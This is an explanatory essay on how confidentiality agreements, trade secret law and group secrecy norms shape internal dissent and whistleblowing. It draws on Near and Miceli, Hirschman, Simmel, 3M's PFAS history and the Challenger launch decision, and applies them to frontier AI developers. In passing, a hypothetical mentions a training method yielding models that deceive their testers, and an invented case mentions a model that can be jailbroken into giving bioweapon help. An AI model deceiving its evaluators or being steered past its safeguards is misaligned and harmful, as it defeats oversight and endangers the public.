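# How confidentiality norms and legal protections shape internal dissent and whistleblowing

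## What internal dissent, whistleblowing and confidentiality are

Whistleblowing is when someone who works or once worked for an organisation discloses illegal, immoral or dangerous practices to someone who may be able to act on them. Internal dissent is disagreement with an organisation's conduct that a member voices inside it. Confidentiality restricts both. Employers keep information secret by contract, law and unwritten custom, and the people who know most about a harm have usually promised not to talk about their work. Much of that secrecy protects things that should be kept private, such as patients' records or a manufacturing process, but rules broad enough to cover these often cover evidence of harm too.

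Nuclear power, finance and defence have long faced this problem. It is now also disputed at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, partly because many of the harms that worry their staff would not be illegal under existing law.

### Near and Miceli's definition

Most researchers start from a definition in *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli. It defines whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. Near and Miceli wanted a framework that others could test, at a time when lawyers and journalists had written nearly everything on the subject.

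A whistleblower must belong to the organisation, which excludes a journalist who uncovers a scandal or a neighbour who smells chemicals. A whistleblower must also lack the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels an unsafe product does not qualify. Whistleblowers can be anonymous, and reporting wrongdoing can be part of their job. Near and Miceli count internal auditors, whose role obliges them to report, because colleagues may still press them to keep quiet. They mention a Defense Department auditor who alleged that he was transferred involuntarily after he reported price-gouging by a supplier of aircraft parts.

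The content of the disclosure is harder to define. "Illegal" is clear enough, but "illegitimate" is a technical term from the sociologist Max Weber. An organisation acts legitimately when its members and the wider society accept that it has the authority to act that way. A practice can lose this legitimacy, as happened when some firms required employees to buy the firm's own products and the employees refused. An employee blows the whistle when he reports something outside the organisation's proper authority, but not when he suggests improvements to a practice he merely dislikes. Near and Miceli rejected an earlier, looser view that counted any attempt to change the organisation as whistleblowing.

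A whistleblower can therefore be mistaken, because it is the observer who judges that a practice is wrong. The managers may think it proper and may know things that the observer does not. A lawful danger can also count as wrongdoing if some members deny that the company has any right to run the risk.

Scholars disagreed in 1985, and still do, about who must receive a complaint for it to count as whistleblowing. Some held that only a complaint to an outsider counts. Others accepted internal complaints if they went to someone other than the immediate supervisor, reasoning that anyone who steps outside the chain of command has in a sense gone public. Near and Miceli counted both internal and external complaints. They argued that either kind challenges the organisation's authority, and that nobody had yet compared the two well enough to justify separating them. They conceded that an internal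 complaint might unfold and end differently from an external one.

Other writers define whistleblowing differently. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide for businesses, reserves "external whistle blowing" for reports to the press or a government agency. It prefers a milder name for other reports, since the great majority of employees tell someone inside the organization and don't want bad publicity. A stricter definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, covers only the release of non-public information outside normal channels as a moral protest. The definition affects survey results, because a survey that counts employees who raise a concern with their boss's boss will find many more whistleblowers than one that counts only those who contact a regulator.

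Near and Miceli also argued that whistleblowing is a process. The observer decides whether the practice is wrong, then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, then whether to punish the person who reported it. The sequence can repeat, and the same person can move from internal dissent to external whistleblowing. For example, someone may complain to an ombudsman without success, go to the newspapers, and then file a new complaint about any retaliation that followed.

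### Exit, voice and loyalty

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman set out the usual way of relating these options. A person who finds that a firm, a school or a state is getting worse can leave (exit) or try to fix things by complaining (voice). Near and Miceli classed whistleblowing as voice.

When a good engineer exits, managers learn that something may be wrong, but if she resigns "for personal reasons" they don't learn what. Voice can explain the problem, but it usually demands more of the employee. Hirschman at first thought that exit generally required no sacrifice unless a person felt loyal, whereas complaint took time, effort and perhaps money. He later qualified this because the protests of 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, reminded him that people sometimes value speaking out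 for its own sake. Still, complaint can bring reprisals, and when it works, those who stayed silent benefit too, so each employee has some reason to wait for a colleague to speak first.

A loyal member puts off leaving. Unless her loyalty is blind, she also has a stronger motive to speak up, because she wants the organization to improve.

Easy exit can weaken voice by drawing away the people best able to use it. When a public school declines and private schools are available, the parents best able to press for reform may be among the first to move their children. The school then faces less pressure and declines further. Something similar could happen at a company whose most safety-minded engineers can easily find other jobs. Leaving may be sensible for each engineer, but the company loses an advocate for safety. Autocratic governments have exploited the same effect by letting their critics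 emigrate or forcing them to.

The option to leave can also strengthen internal dissent. A credible threat to leave gives weight to a complaint, especially from someone hard to replace, and people with somewhere else to go may fear reprisals less. The effect depends largely on whether dissenters threaten to leave or simply go, and on whether managers respond more to losing staff or to argument.

The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell distinguished between vertical voice, which members address to those in charge, and horizontal voice, the ordinary talk in which they compare complaints. Hirschman later took up this distinction. Members usually have to talk to one another before they can take an organised complaint to those in charge. A confidentiality rule that stops colleagues from discussing a project with one another may therefore prevent a complaint from forming, before anyone considers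 going to a regulator.

Resigning in protest is exit, and it is also voice if the person gives reasons. It becomes whistleblowing only if those reasons disclose a practice covered by Near and Miceli's definition. A person can still blow the whistle after leaving, because the definition includes former members. An open letter is voice that several people exercise publicly together. It may reveal nothing new, and its signatories need not disclose any particular wrong. In 2024, for example, current and former OpenAI employees signed a letter that demanded protection by calling for a "right to warn" about AI.

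A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the purpose. An employee who sends a reporter photographs of next year's phone has leaked information but is not a whistleblower.

### What NDAs, non-disparagement agreements and trade secret law forbid

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids a person from sharing specified information. Technology employers often draft NDAs broadly and present them with the hiring paperwork. An NDA doesn't restrict opinions, so a former employee bound only by an NDA may publicly call the company reckless, as long as they reveal nothing the contract covers.

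A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the other party, even criticism based wholly on public facts. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives the example of exit terms that OpenAI put to departing staff, which would essentially have required them to avoid criticising the company for the rest of their lives.

Trade secret law applies even without a signed confidentiality agreement. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. At an AI company, an obvious candidate is the model weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training produces and that make up the finished model. Wrongfully disclosing a trade secret is illegal under state and federal law in the United States and may lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges.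 Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

One remark can fall under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), trade secret law and a non-disparagement agreement. Suppose a former researcher writes that her old employer's new training method produces models that deceive their testers, and that the managers were irresponsible to use it. Reporting the test result may breach her NDA, describing the method may disclose a trade secret, and calling the managers irresponsible may breach her non-disparagement agreement. If she had discussed only results the company had published, only the non-disparagement agreement would apply.

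Trust, loyalty and custom also keep people quiet at work about a good deal that no document mentions. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce an NDA against a legitimate whistleblower. But an employee deciding whether to speak cannot count on that, so the contract may deter her even where a court would have refused to enforce it.

### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI company tests a new model and finds that, with a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around its safeguards), the model gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company decides to release it anyway. LawAI uses much the same example to show how a grave danger might arise without anyone breaking the law. Three engineers know the test results.

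The first objects in the launch meeting, which is both internal dissent and voice. Whether it is also whistleblowing depends on what she objects to. If she thinks another month of testing would be wise but accepts that the decision is the company's, Near and Miceli would not count her as a whistleblower. If she thinks that no company has the right to run this risk, the content of her objection qualifies, but her audience may not. Her manager and her team are the ordinary chain of command, and Near and Miceli left open whether a report at that level differs in kind from any other. If she took the same objection over her manager's head to the board, she would be a whistleblower under their definition, but not under definitions that require an outside recipient. She has leaked nothing, assuming that everyone in the room had access to the results.

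The second engineer tells a regulator. This is whistleblowing on every definition above, unless the last one is read strictly to require evidence of moral protest. It is no longer internal dissent, though he may have tried that first. It may be a leak, because his employer did not authorise the disclosure. A disclosure that the law authorises is not a leak, even if the employer forbids it, but the trade secret immunity covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, and he may not suspect any. A protected disclosure, meaning a report for which the law forbids retaliation, has its own legal test, which a sincere whistleblower can fail.

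The third sends files to a journalist. She has leaked, and she has very likely broken her NDA. She is also a whistleblower in Near and Miceli's sense, because a newspaper can bring about action even though it can't order it. Their article opens with a disgruntled employee who tells the press about uncorrected flaws at a nuclear plant. His grudge does not disqualify him under their definition, but the stricter definition requires a moral protest.

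What she puts in the envelope also matters. If she sends only the test results, she is both leaking and whistleblowing. If she adds the model's source code and a list of salaries, those parts are probably just a leak. The code may also be a trade secret, and she has no immunity for disclosing it to a journalist, who is neither an official nor her lawyer. Her employer will then talk about the code and her defenders about the test results, though she disclosed both.

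### Staff as a source of information about AI developers

The regulator and the journalist in these cases learned of the danger only because somebody inside told them. Outsiders often depend on insiders in the same way with frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It listed gaps in what the public knows about how developers acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what happens after release. It recommended whistleblower protection and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators as ways to learn more than developers choose to publish.

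The legal scholar Sonia Katyal had reached a similar position out of concern about discrimination. In her 2019 law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, she observed that many algorithms are proprietary and so are hard to obtain through discovery, the process by which a party to a lawsuit gets evidence from the other side. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may have no way to find out why. Katyal proposed whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy. Her example was Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, who risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements when he disclosed that the firm had harvested roughly 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. A series of federal inquiries followed.

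Wylie, though, described things a firm had already done, so investigators could look for records of them. An engineer who warns of what a model might do after release is making a prediction, often after seeing only part of the company's evidence, and an outsider may struggle to check it without access to the model or the test data. Wider disclosure also carries risks. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and methods by hiring the right employees, and public details of a dangerous capability could help someone else reproduce it.

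## Secrecy as a group norm

Contracts can forbid employees to talk, but groups at work also enforce secrecy themselves. They reward members who stay quiet and punish those who don't. Colleagues might, for example, stop having lunch with someone who talks. Groups often enforce secrecy this way even over matters that no lawyer has told them to protect.

### How a shared secret binds its holders

Much later work draws on *The Sociology of Secrecy*, a 1906 essay by the German sociologist Georg Simmel. He observed that people value a thing more when others have to do without it. Children boast that they know something the others don't, sometimes when there is no secret, and adults easily assume that whatever someone hides must be important. Knowing a secret therefore gives a person some standing, almost regardless of what the secret is.

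Keeping a secret is also a strain. Its holder feels its full power only when revealing it, so the temptation to gossip or confess never quite goes away. A group that depends on secrecy has to trust every member to resist, and Simmel thought this trust was unusually fragile. Colleagues can judge someone's courage or intelligence from experience, but a careless moment or a bad mood is enough to give a secret away. Years of discretion are therefore only limited evidence that a member will stay discreet. Members have to keep renewing their trust in one another, and being trusted puts moral pressure on them to live up to it.

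Secrecy also gives members reasons to get along. Few people are eligible to join, so each is hard to replace. An angry member might talk, so quarrels are dangerous for everyone. A small body can also usually agree more easily when nobody is watching. Simmel mentions an English statesman who attributed the cabinet's strength to the secrecy of its meetings.

Georg Simmel warned that secrecy can encourage what he called group egoism. A group that acts in public must at least claim that its aims serve the wider society, which restrains it a little, but a secret group doesn't have to make this claim. Its members can still feel that they are behaving well, because the group often asks them for sacrifices and it may be hard to name anyone who profits personally.

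Simmel based his account of secret societies, such as the Freemasons, the druids and various criminal bands, on historical examples rather than systematic evidence. A company is less closed than these groups, since its existence is public and its staff go home to people who know nothing about their project. But Simmel regarded many features of secret societies as exaggerated versions of ordinary group life, so weaker forms of the same effects should appear in ordinary firms.

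*Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) reports seven studies of secrecy in employment, with 12,211 participants. In one, 592 full-time workers in the United States and Britain described 3,046 secrets they were keeping or had once kept for an employer, about such things as layoffs, products and wrongdoing. Current secrets made people feel slightly more isolated and slightly higher in status than former ones did. In an experiment, 771 workers each read a job advertisement, some of which said the job involved confidential information and non-disclosure agreements. Workers who read about secrecy did not expect the job to be more stressful, but they expected it to bring more isolation, and also more status and meaning, by between a quarter and two-fifths of a point on a seven-point scale.

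The status seems to come specifically from keeping a secret for an organisation. In an experiment with 607 people, those who recalled a secret they were keeping for their employer reported more status and meaning than those who recalled one they were keeping for a friend, a coworker or their family. In another experiment, with 460 people, secrets were more isolating when employees had to keep them from some colleagues as well as from outsiders.

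Slepian and colleagues drew their largest sample from a 2016 survey of American federal employees. About 35 per cent of the 8,419 people in the analysis either handled national security secrets or had recently been asked by their agency to sign a non-disclosure agreement. On five-point scales, these employees scored 0.06 higher than the others for stress and 0.13 higher for meaningful work. The gap in meaningful work fell to about 0.07 after the researchers allowed for rank and other characteristics. The differences are very small, and the survey can't show that secrecy caused them. Job satisfaction did not consistently differ between the two groups.

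None of the studies measured whether employees became less willing to report harm. They suggest that keeping an employer's secrets gives people a feeling of status, which they would presumably lose if they disclosed those secrets, but not how much that feeling matters compared with, say, worry about a dangerous product. Slepian and colleagues advise managers to relieve the isolation by encouraging camaraderie among employees who share a secret. If Simmel was right, this would also make it harder for any of them to go against the group.

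### Why offices and companies keep more secret than they need to

Max Weber, whose idea of legitimacy Near and Miceli borrowed, thought officials conceal far more than their work requires. In his posthumous *Economy and Society* (1922), he accepted that some official secrecy has a practical purpose, since a general can't publish his plans. But he argued that officials have power over politicians because they know more. Secrecy preserves that advantage even where disclosure would do no practical damage, and a poorly informed parliament can't easily overrule a department. Weber called the official secret an invention of bureaucracy and believed officials defended it more fanatically than anything else.

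The organisation scholars Costas and Grey argue in *Secrecy at Work* (2016) that hiding information can make it seem valuable, whereas most writers on the subject assume that organisations hide information because it is valuable. On their account, an organisation with an ingrained habit of secrecy may hide a good deal for no functional reason.

A secret can serve several purposes at once. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared people who work together to a team of actors performing for an audience, and he distinguished several kinds of secret that a team keeps. A dark secret is a fact that contradicts the image the team presents, such as a surgeon's record of botched operations. A strategic secret conceals what the team intends or is able to do, so that rivals can't prepare for it. An inside secret, perhaps a project's code name, mainly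 marks out the people who know it, and revealing it might do little damage.

Suppose a few engineers find a flaw in next year's product. Their results contradict what the company tells customers and would help a competitor, and the engineers may enjoy being among the few who know. A manager who wants to keep the results quiet can sincerely say he is worried about the competitor.

Ambitious employees can also gain their bosses' trust by being discreet. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at several large American companies in the early 1980s. The managers depended heavily on their immediate superiors and described an unwritten code: don't go around your boss, tell him what he wants to hear, and don't report what he doesn't want reported. A subordinate who kept quiet about one awkward matter showed his boss that he could be trusted with others.

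Jackall described an accountant he called Brady, who found financial irregularities at his company, pressed the matter and lost his job. When Jackall put the case to managers elsewhere, they tended to fault Brady for failing to understand how companies work. Interviews like these can show what managers believed about advancement, but not how often silence led to promotion.

### Formal, informal and open secrecy

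Costas and Grey distinguish formal from informal secrecy by how people enforce it. Formal secrecy rests on written rules or law, as with Google's search algorithm, and contracts are one of its main tools. Informal secrecy rests on trust and social norms, and their example is gossip about Steve Jobs's illness before Apple announced it. Informal secrecy includes what they call public secrecy, more familiar as the "open secret", which everyone involved knows but nobody openly discusses. Their example is how military units have often dealt with homosexuality.

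Informal secrecy has no written rules about who may know what. *Everyday secrecy* (Fan and Grey, 2021) examines how people manage without them. Fan spent three months as an intern at a British media company, whose staff knew that she was studying informal communication but not that she was especially interested in confidential gossip. People signal that gossip is confidential with phrases such as "keep this between us", but they often have to guess what the phrase covers. "Don't tell anyone" may mean that telling one colleague is fine but telling another is a serious offence. Fan and Grey conclude that confidential gossip draws people into a group, or shuts them out of it, more strongly than ordinary gossip does. The study relies on one researcher in one company, so it is better evidence of how the practice works than of how common it is.

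Secrecy can also reinforce itself. Costas and Grey explain that a group needs certain conditions to keep a secret, such as rules or mutual trust, and that keeping it has consequences, such as a stronger sense of identity among those who know. These consequences can become the conditions for more secrecy. For example, members of a team that hides a delay from head office might learn that they can rely on one another and begin to see head office as outsiders. If a more serious fault then appears, they already know whom to tell, and they also have the earlier deception to protect. Costas and Grey illustrate their theory with material from an intelligence agency and several professional services firms, but they don't offer it as a test.

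The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel argued in *The Elephant in the Room* (2006) that people have to cooperate to keep quiet about an open secret. One person avoids mentioning the subject, and the other avoids asking about it or noticing it. If either stops cooperating, the silence ends.

Zerubavel thought that such silences grow stronger as more people join in. If only one person ignores a colleague's drinking, she might doubt her own judgement or be trying to be tactful. When she sees ten others ignoring it too, she may conclude that it isn't a problem, or that mentioning it would offend all ten. Nobody can then mention the silence either, because asking "why have we never talked about this?" accuses everyone in the room. But the silence depends on everyone's cooperation, so once a few people speak, the others have less reason to hold back.

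### The argument that secrecy norms conceal harm

One can combine these ideas into an argument against secretive organisations:

1. In a group that values secrecy, keeping its secrets marks a person as a loyal member.
2. Members therefore treat disclosure as betrayal, whatever the person's reasons for it.
3. The norm applies to anything the group keeps secret, so it protects harmful secrets along with harmless ones.

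If all this is true, a harmful practice can continue among people who know about it, even if most of them privately want it to stop.

Police officers depend on one another for their safety, and their norm of secrecy is widely known as the code of silence. *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority* (2000), by the criminologist David Weisburd and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 925 American officers from 121 departments. About 52 per cent agreed that it was not unusual for officers to turn a blind eye to improper conduct by others, and 61 per cent disagreed that officers always report serious criminal abuses of authority by their colleagues. About 67 per cent thought that an officer who reported a colleague was likely to get the cold shoulder.

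Yet only about 17 per cent agreed that the code of silence was an essential part of the trust that good policing needs. Many officers apparently expected colleagues to enforce a norm that they did not defend themselves. Some may have given interviewers the answer that sounded respectable. Officers may also have overestimated how strongly their colleagues believed in the code, so the norm could persist with few sincere supporters. The survey covered attitudes and other officers' behaviour, so it can't be used to measure how often anyone actually stayed silent.

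A secrecy norm probably offers the most protection to harms that members can tell themselves are minor or uncertain. *The Measurement of Police Integrity* (2000), by Carl Klockars and colleagues, surveyed 3,235 officers in 30 American agencies about whether they would report various kinds of misconduct. Most said they would not report a colleague who accepted free meals, but most said they would report one who took a bribe or stole from a found wallet. People tend to make themselves look better when they answer hypothetical questions, but the results do suggest that officers' loyalty to colleagues depends on how serious the misconduct is.

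The usual view is that secrecy itself is morally neutral. Simmel said so plainly, and added that people also hide their good deeds to avoid seeming to seek praise. The philosopher Sissela Bok, in *Secrets* (1982), warned against defining secrecy as deceptive or discreditable, because that judges the practice before examining it. Costas and Grey give the example of a hospital, where we would think it equally unethical to fail to keep patients' records secret and to use secrecy to conceal malpractice.

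The reply is right, but it doesn't refute the argument, which relies on a norm of silence that applies to good and bad secrets alike and would fail if groups kept only good ones. The reply does show that a secretive organisation isn't necessarily hiding something terrible, since a hospital may enforce silence as strictly as a criminal gang.

Medical confidentiality also has features that many workplace secrets lack. It protects the patient, who can usually waive it. The law makes exceptions for certain infectious diseases, and in 1976 California's supreme court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. When a company conceals a danger, the people at risk usually can't waive the secrecy, because they don't know about it. Bok was warier of secrecy by powerful institutions than by individuals, partly because secrecy shuts out criticism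 that might correct mistakes.

### 3M and the chemicals in human blood

In May 2024 ProPublica and *The New Yorker* published Sharon Lerner's investigation into what the manufacturer 3M knew about PFAS, a family of very persistent synthetic chemicals. 3M used one of them, PFOS, and related compounds in Scotchgard stain repellent, food packaging and firefighting foam, and PFOS had spread from the company's products into the blood of people around the world. Lerner drew on company documents and interviews with former staff, especially the chemist Kris Hansen.

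In 1975 two academic scientists found a fluorine compound in human blood and asked 3M whether its products could be the source. A 3M chemist, Richard Newmark, later told Hansen that his laboratory had identified the compound as PFOS and that company lawyers had urged it not to admit this. This was formal secrecy, because the request came through official channels from people whose job was to protect the company. By the end of the 1970s the company had also found in animal studies that high doses of PFOS killed monkeys. It now had what Goffman calls a dark secret, because these findings conflicted with the expectation that household products are safe.

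Informal secrecy seems to have done much to keep this history hidden over the next two decades. Hansen joined 3M in the mid-1990s knowing nothing about it. In 1997 her manager, Jim Johnson, told her that an outside laboratory had found a contaminant in American Red Cross blood it had been using as a clean comparison for the blood of 3M's factory workers. He asked her to find out whether the laboratory had made a mistake. She found PFOS in sample after sample. Long after he retired, Johnson told Lerner that he had known for years that PFOS was probably in the public's blood. Lerner describes him as loyal to the company and mentions no rule that stopped him from telling Hansen.

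Newmark also knew about the contamination, but Hansen and the public did not. It seems to have been an open secret among some of the older scientists, though the evidence for this is what a few people recalled many years later.

Her superiors suggested that her equipment was contaminated. She cleaned it, tested it again and looked for blood that contained no PFOS. She finally found some in samples taken from American military recruits around the time of the Korean War, before products containing the chemical were widespread. When she presented her results to senior executives, including the chief executive, she remembers them asking who had told her to do the research.

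Soon afterwards her job changed, and she could run only the tests a supervisor requested and share the results only with that supervisor. This was formal secrecy again, but inside the company. It took away what O'Donnell would call her horizontal voice, the chance to compare notes with colleagues and work out what the results meant.

The concealment was incomplete. In 1998, 3M told the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had found PFOS in the general public's blood, but maintained that this posed no substantial risk. In 2000 it announced that it would stop making the chemical. Without admitting wrongdoing, it paid $1.5 million in 2006 to settle the agency's claims that it had failed to report information about chemical risks. 3M told Lerner that its handling of PFAS had changed as the science and society's expectations changed.

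Group loyalty can't explain all of this, since 3M also had a lot of money at stake. It may not even be the main reason Hansen kept quiet. She stayed at the company for more than twenty years afterwards, and she told Lerner that for much of that time she believed her superiors when they said PFOS was harmless.

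## How harm stays hidden without a plan to hide it

The 3M lawyers in Newmark's account were trying to keep a secret, but news of a danger can also fail to reach the people who need it when nobody is trying to hide anything. Each specialist may know only part of the problem, summaries leave out awkward details, and staff get used to a fault that once alarmed them. Organisational secrecy, strictly defined, is intentional, but these failures can leave the people at risk just as ignorant. They also give a would-be whistleblower less to report, since there may be no cover-up or broken rule.

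The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. A month earlier, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan had been invited to write a paper on secrecy in organisations. She chose Challenger, and the paper grew into a book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which made two of her ideas widely known.

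Structural secrecy is Diane Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's ordinary arrangements keep people from seeing a whole problem. Departments divide the work, reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, and formal rules determine which events must be reported. Deliberate secrecy can make this worse. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, mentions a tendency to keep information within each silo.

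The normalisation of deviance happens when people gradually accept something they would once have treated as a warning. They find an unexpected fault, study it and decide it is tolerable. The next fault then looks serious only if it is worse than the last.

### The O-ring record

Each shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the booster's segments, with the second as a backup for the first. In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the history of these seals. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

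In a 1977 test, pressure made a joint open slightly when it should have closed, which loosened the grip on the rings. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and he drafted two memos of protest that his branch chief signed. The Commission found no reply to them, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. When Challenger flew, Thiokol and Marshall were still arguing about how far the joint opened.

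On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the seal as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters approved a waiver. Several managers involved still believed that the backup would usually work.

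Two more primary rings eroded on a flight in February 1984. By then Thiokol and Marshall were calculating how much damage a ring could survive. They estimated the greatest likely erosion at 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so they recommended flying with a margin of about 5 per cent.

One of their safety checks was probably adding to the damage. Before each flight, technicians tested the joint for leaks with compressed air, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The first nine flights had only one problem in the joints between segments, but after the test pressure there rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the missions had one. Engineers on both sides knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because it made the test more reliable.

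In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (about 12°C), the coldest launch until then, and soot got past two of the primary rings between segments. Thiokol prepared a detailed analysis, and Marshall's managers saw an 18-page briefing which warned that cold made such leaks more likely. Headquarters received a one-page version that didn't mention temperature.

That April, gas eroded a primary ring in a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and the ring never sealed. The backup ring eroded too, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold until someone resolves the problem or justifies flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers responsible for launches didn't know the constraint existed.

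Vaughan's two processes can reinforce each other, as they did here. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, was supposed to receive a report of every in-flight anomaly. He testified that he got none about O-ring erosion because the booster project did not class it as an anomaly. Once engineers had accepted the damage as normal, the anomaly reporting system no longer covered it.

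In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on all the damage to date and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought this briefing alone should have led NASA to fix the problem before the next flight. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his vice president in July that a failed joint could kill people. In October, another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a memo with the word "HELP!" Ebeling also told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said he had, but "unfortunately, not to the right people."

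In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although the repair was not finished. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, testified that he did so "because I was asked to". Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this entry was a mistake.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Testimony to the Commission describes the call in detail. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber and slow the seal, and later compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of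 a sponge. But he couldn't quantify the risk when asked, and another participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F.

The managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage, and these showed no clear pattern with temperature. Nobody had hidden the data on the undamaged flights, but it had not been combined with the rest. When the Commission later did this, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

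George Hardy of Marshall said that Thiokol's recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they felt that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's four managers decided to recommend launching. Lund later explained that NASA normally made the company prove it was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the motor would fail and couldn't.

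When the call resumed, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Marshall's staff had not heard the argument in Utah because Thiokol had muted the line. Boisjoly testified that he had already had his say and accepted that managers were entitled to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call, but the NASA managers told him the decision wasn't his concern. A colleague had suggested warning Aldrich, but Reinartz chose not to. When Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night, he talked about the weather at sea, where ships would have to recover the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings because he considered the question resolved at his own level without breaking any launch rule.

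The engineers had therefore dissented clearly and in time. The people with the final say over the launch never heard them.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The Commission held the managers responsible. It criticised Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, and concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice to please a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous.

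In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she initially picked Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct and chose three of the most controversial apparent rule violations to study closely. Thirteen months into the project, she found that the managers' actions had complied with NASA's rules. She went on to use more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and concluded that the disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

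Her account explains why so many competent people, including engineers, approved flight after flight with damaged seals, which a story about reckless managers doesn't. It is less convincing about the final evening. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that she had substituted culture for power. In his view, the managers had the authority to overrule the engineers and used it. Mason's remark to Lund about hats and Reinartz's decision not to tell Aldrich both support this view.

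Managers who followed the rules may still have been responsible, because the rules left them a good deal of discretion. Mulloy, for example, could waive a constraint he had imposed himself. A manager may sincerely misjudge a risk and still be to blame for not passing on a clear warning he heard a few hours earlier.

Vaughan saw the same pattern in the loss of NASA's shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and worried engineers asked for military images of the damage. Managers refused, as Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited*. The official investigators also blamed a history of normalised faults, but this isn't independent support for her theory because she largely wrote that chapter of their report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

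### When people take silence for agreement

Boisjoly and Thompson spoke up, but many employees in their position would not have. In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organisational silence", in which employees widely withhold concerns because they think speaking up is dangerous or useless. They traced it partly to managers who dislike bad news and who assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to keep decisions to themselves and seldom ask for criticism. Employees notice this, compare experiences and come to agree that speaking up isn't worth it. In a survey of 845 line managers cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

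Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) about problems they had not raised with their bosses. According to Psych Safety's summary, the interviewees came from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and worked in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. The most common subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5 per cent had kept quiet about.

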